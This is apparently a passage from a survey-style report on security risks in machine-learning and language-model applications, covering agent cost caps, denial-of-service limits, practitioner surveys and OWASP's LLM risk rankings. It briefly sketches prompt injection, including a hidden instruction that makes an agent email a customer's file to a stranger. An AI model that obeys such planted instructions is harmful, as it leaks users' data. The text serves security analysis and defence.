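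Few developers seem to have such limits. In a random sample of 95 public code repositories for connecting tools to agents, the researchers found a working safeguard in 17. Only one of those safeguards limited cost. Applications that use this code may have their own limits, which the sample would not show.

Agents can also overspend with no attacker involved. Khan collected 63 reports of this, many from software that kept retrying a failed step. Most existing tools raise an alarm or stop the agent only after it has spent the money. Khan's program estimates the cost before each call, reserves that amount and refuses the call if it would exceed the budget. Spending never exceeded the budget in 160 live runs, and the program never refused a call it should have allowed.

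The estimate has to be cautious. The standard version typically reserves four to six times the real cost, so an agent with $4 left might be unable to make a call that would cost $1. A more exact estimate delays each call by one to two seconds. For reasoning models, Khan recommends relying mainly on the provider's own controls, because hidden reasoning can cost more than the estimate.

Agents that share a budget can also overspend it if they all check it at the same moment. Suppose $1 remains and five agents each try to spend 80 cents. If all five check the balance before any of them has paid, they will spend $4 in total. An unprotected counter exceeded its budget in all 30 of Khan's tests of this case, but a counter that lets only one agent at a time check the balance and reserve money never did.

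Per-token pricing discourages attackers who pay for their own requests, but it moves the loss to the customer when an agent reads a malicious page or an attacker uses a stolen key. A spending cap limits that loss, but the agent stops working once it reaches the cap, so the attacker may still cause an outage for that customer.

### Limits that do not depend on recognising an attack

Older machine-learning defences, such as spam filters and adversarial training, mostly deal with malicious content, and attackers respond by making inputs that the defence was not prepared for. A cap on tokens applies whatever the prompt contains, so rewording the prompt does not help an attacker exceed it. Gu and colleagues observe that a detector may become less effective as attackers adapt, and that the harm a cap does to honest users depends on where the operator sets it.

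Denial of service requires a large amount of work, which an operator can measure and limit. This approach has no counterpart in evasion, where a single wrong answer may be all the attacker needs.

Gu and colleagues describe tests of both approaches on the image-recognition system that sends difficult pictures to a shared model in the cloud. Twelve ways of cleaning up pictures, such as compression and blurring, failed once the attacker accounted for them. The attacker could again get at least 99.8% of the altered pictures sent to the cloud.

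A defence called Bounded Escalation limits how many pictures each source may send, regardless of their content, and gives priority to logged-in users. These limits protected logged-in users, but an attacker with many identities could still overload the service for everyone else. The researchers then limited the total number of pictures from all sources that had not logged in, and the 99th-percentile delay for honest users fell from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But the service turned away 52.1% of honest requests from users who had not logged in, up from 2.8%. Their devices had to use a weaker model instead, and overall accuracy for honest users fell from 89.7% to 85.5%.

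## How practitioners ranked the risks before and after language models

Defences cost money, so companies have to decide which attacks to prepare for. Surveys and rankings show how people who build and protect machine-learning systems judged the risks before and after chatbots became common. No group of practitioners answered the same survey questions in both periods, so the comparison is rough.

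### What 28 organisations feared in 2020

*Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. At each one, the Microsoft team spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. The sample left out start-ups, and most of the organisations worked in security-sensitive fields such as healthcare, banking and government.

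The interviewers went through a list of 11 attacks and asked which one would affect the organisation most.

| Attack | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Model stealing | 6 |
| Model inversion | 4 |
| Backdoors | 4 |
| Membership inference | 3 |
| Evasion | 2 |
| Five other attacks | 0 |

The answers add up to 29, so either one count is wrong or someone gave two answers. Poisoning and backdoors together received nearly half. The researchers suggest this is because people remembered Microsoft's Tay chatbot, and one financial company named Tay as the kind of failure it feared. The researchers also write that organisations cared most about attacks that could breach privacy, but the table hardly supports this, since inversion and membership inference together received only seven answers.

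The list included neither denial of service nor getting a model to output its training text, an attack researchers demonstrated on GPT-2 later that year. The closest option to that attack was a dishonest provider recovering a customer's training data, and nobody chose it.

Only five of the organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning to base their answers on. Of the 25 that said whether they had the tools to secure their systems, 22 said they did not. One security analyst worried mainly about targeted phishing emails and malware, and said attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

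### What 139 practitioners had experienced

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 people, mostly machine-learning engineers, researchers and data scientists. The anonymous questionnaire first asked respondents for the most pressing security challenges in their work, before mentioning any particular attack. The researchers then sorted the answers by subject, sometimes counting one answer under several subjects.

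Problems with data, such as leaks, sensitive records and safe sharing, came up 52 times. Ordinary security problems came up 35 times, attacks on machine learning 21 times and privacy 16 times. Seven answers named poisoning, three named evasion and one named model stealing. Protecting data was therefore already a major concern, but few people connected it with attacks on a model.

The next question was whether respondents had experienced "a circumvention of your AI based workflows, products or systems". Twenty-four people, or 17.3%, said yes and described the worst case:

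| Type of incident | Reports |
|---|---|
| Too vague to classify | 9 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other ordinary security problem | 4 |
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |

Only 3.6% of the sample clearly described an attack on machine learning, and even that may be too high. Two of the three evasion reports concerned image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them deliberately. In one of the poisoning reports, which was more convincing, a partner company's employees who felt threatened by automation had stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data.

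Respondents also rated how relevant five attacks were to their work. Poisoning again came first, followed by evasion, then backdoors, membership inference and model stealing, which were close together. But every respondent was asked about poisoning first, and Grosse and colleagues suspected that people had grown tired by the later questions. The survey also included an invented attack that made no sense, which received by far the lowest ratings, though some people still considered it highly relevant.

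Respondents who said they knew about attacks on machine learning rated all five real attacks as more relevant than other respondents did. Low concern may therefore partly reflect low awareness. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) describes another survey, by Boenisch and colleagues, which found that practitioners had low awareness of security and privacy threats because they prioritized making their systems work.

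The respondents' reasons are more informative than their ratings. Twenty-one answers about membership inference mentioned a data breach, the most common reason given for concern about any attack. One respondent worried that someone could query the company's model "to generate training data", which is a description of training-data extraction. Others dismissed the privacy attacks because their data was public or because outsiders could not query their models. Seven dismissed model stealing because outsiders had no such access. That may well have been true of their own systems, but anyone with an account can query a public chatbot.

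Grosse and colleagues did not ask about availability either. The closest reports came from two people whose computing resources had been stolen, in one case by cryptocurrency miners. Few people would call an outage a "circumvention", so the survey probably missed any outages. Neither survey can show that practitioners at the time were unconcerned about denial of service.

### OWASP's lists from 2023 to 2026

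In 2023, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for ranking web-application flaws, published its first list of risks for applications built on language models. A second edition, dated 2025, came out in November 2024, and a third in August 2026. The table shows six of the ten entries.

| Risk | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
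| Sensitive information disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Data and model poisoning | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | 4, as "model denial of service" | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9, as "overreliance" | 9 | 7 |

Prompt injection is input that makes a model behave in ways the application's developer did not intend. Excessive agency means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its task requires.

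Poisoning came first in both older surveys but has dropped a place in each new edition of OWASP's list. Prompt injection has always led that list, although evasion, the most similar older attack, received only two answers in the 2020 interviews. The difference is partly due to who answered, since OWASP relies on volunteers interested in the security of language models, whereas the 2020 interviews included organisations that had barely heard of attacks on machine learning.

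Denial of service started in fourth place, fell to tenth and then rose to sixth. The category also became broader. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* covers any application that allows excessive and uncontrolled inference, whether the result is an outage, a large bill or a stolen model, which had been a separate entry in 2023. The broader category still ranked tenth in 2025, so voters evidently found other risks more pressing that year.

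The 2026 edition emphasizes cost more. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes the edition's warning that attackers can trigger "disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost to themselves". Agents add to the problem because one request can lead to dozens or hundreds of operations, Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs.

### How OWASP combined votes and incidents

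The first two editions relied on practitioners' judgement alone. For the third, OWASP collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Automatic classifiers found enough detail in 6,639 of them, or 86%, to assign a category. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that the risks had been purely theoretical in the first year, and that the third edition was the first with enough data to influence the ranking.

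The vote still counted for about 75% of the ranking and the incidents for 25%. OWASP gave the incidents less weight so that one unusual year of data could not override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. The incidents can still change an entry's rank when they differ widely from the votes.

The voters' ranking and the incident data agreed on sensitive information disclosure, which Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes as the entry in which OWASP has the most confidence. They also largely agreed on excessive agency. But misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident data, and it ended up seventh.

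Voters ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

OWASP presumably combined scores, such as each risk's share of the vote, rather than ranks. Prompt injection could have had a large lead in those scores, whereas a weighted average of ranks could hardly have kept it in first place. If prompt injection was first in the vote and eleventh in the incidents, its average rank would be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. If information disclosure was second in both, its average would be 2, which would place it ahead.

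OWASP attributes the low number of prompt-injection incidents to a "defense effect", in which teams work so hard to stop these attacks that few successful ones reach a public database. This may be right, but the same explanation would fit any risk with a low count, and the incident records can't be used to test it. The way OWASP sorted the incidents may also have lowered the count, because attackers usually inject a prompt to achieve something else. If a hidden instruction makes an agent email a customer's file to a stranger, someone classifying the incident could reasonably count it as information disclosure or excessive agency.

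### What the incident counts leave out

Vulnerability databases list flaws in particular software products so that users know what to update. They are better suited to a bug that exposes a chatbot's logs than to a model that outputs a memorised phone number, which may involve no faulty code. An outage of a hosted service may also go unlisted, since its customers have nothing to install. OWASP's collection therefore probably over-counts software flaws compared with memorised text and overloaded servers.

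An entry also does not prove that anyone exploited the flaw, and a flaw that affected one company counts as much as one that affected thousands. In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues asked researchers to register attacks on machine learning in such databases, but acknowledged that it was unclear how to score the attacks' severity.

A further problem is that a single category can cover different kinds of failure. OWASP defines sensitive information disclosure as exposing confidential, regulated, privileged or proprietary data through an unauthorised channel. According to Infosecurity Magazine, this typically happens when users enter sensitive data that later reaches other people. The definition would cover a model that repeats an email address from its training text, but also an application that sends one customer's file to another customer. It would also cover the ordinary software faults behind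 the well-known leaks at OpenAI and DeepSeek.

Some leaks also belong to other entries. Hidden instructions come under "hidden context exposure", in eighth place, but Invicti points out that a password in those instructions is also a case of information disclosure. SC Media explains that the ninth entry, on the databases that models search for relevant text, includes flaws that let one customer infer what is in another's documents. Information disclosure ranks second, which is good evidence that practitioners take leaks seriously but does not show how common training-data leakage is.

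Unbounded consumption can also include a mix of problems, such as prompts that use a lot of computation, stolen API keys, mass copying of a model's answers and agents that accidentally run out of control. But by definition it must involve inference, so reflection attacks like those on DeepSeek fall outside it, as they do in NIST's taxonomy.

Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* attributes the rise to sixth place to the vote, in which practitioners ranked the risk higher because they could now see the cost of excessive use on their invoices. The rise is therefore evidence that concern about cost has grown, but not that denial-of-service attacks have become more common.

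### New risks or familiar ones

Some practitioners see the risks of language models as a new kind of problem. CrowdStrike says the main risks in web applications are flaws such as poor authentication and access control, while those in language models lie in the model's behaviour, its training and the actions it takes.

Prompt injection is the strongest example. In an older attack called SQL injection, someone types database commands into a form, and a poorly written program runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the commands and the user's text to the database separately. A language model receives its instructions and the text it processes together in one prompt, and nobody has found an equally reliable way to separate them. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the two attacks had seemed comparable in 2023, when people thought they could largely avoid prompt injection with enough care.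 He now considers it unavoidable.

Others see the risks as familiar problems in a new product. Mend.io argues that most of the work OWASP recommends is not new, because security teams have used limited permissions, short-lived credentials and rate limits for twenty years. OWASP's 2025 entry on unbounded consumption refers readers to "uncontrolled resource consumption", a class already in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. All these companies sell security products, and either argument can help sell them, because a new risk may call for a new tool and a familiar one suits the tools a company already offers.

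Denial of service is mostly an old problem. Servers had finite capacity long before language models, and quotas, timeouts and spending limits still work. The main change is that operators now have to limit tokens as well as requests.

Leakage is harder to classify as an old or a new risk. Exposed databases and misdirected files are old privacy problems that already worried practitioners in 2022, and a company can respond by closing the database or correcting the permissions. The newer problem is memorised text, which neither step removes from a model's weights.
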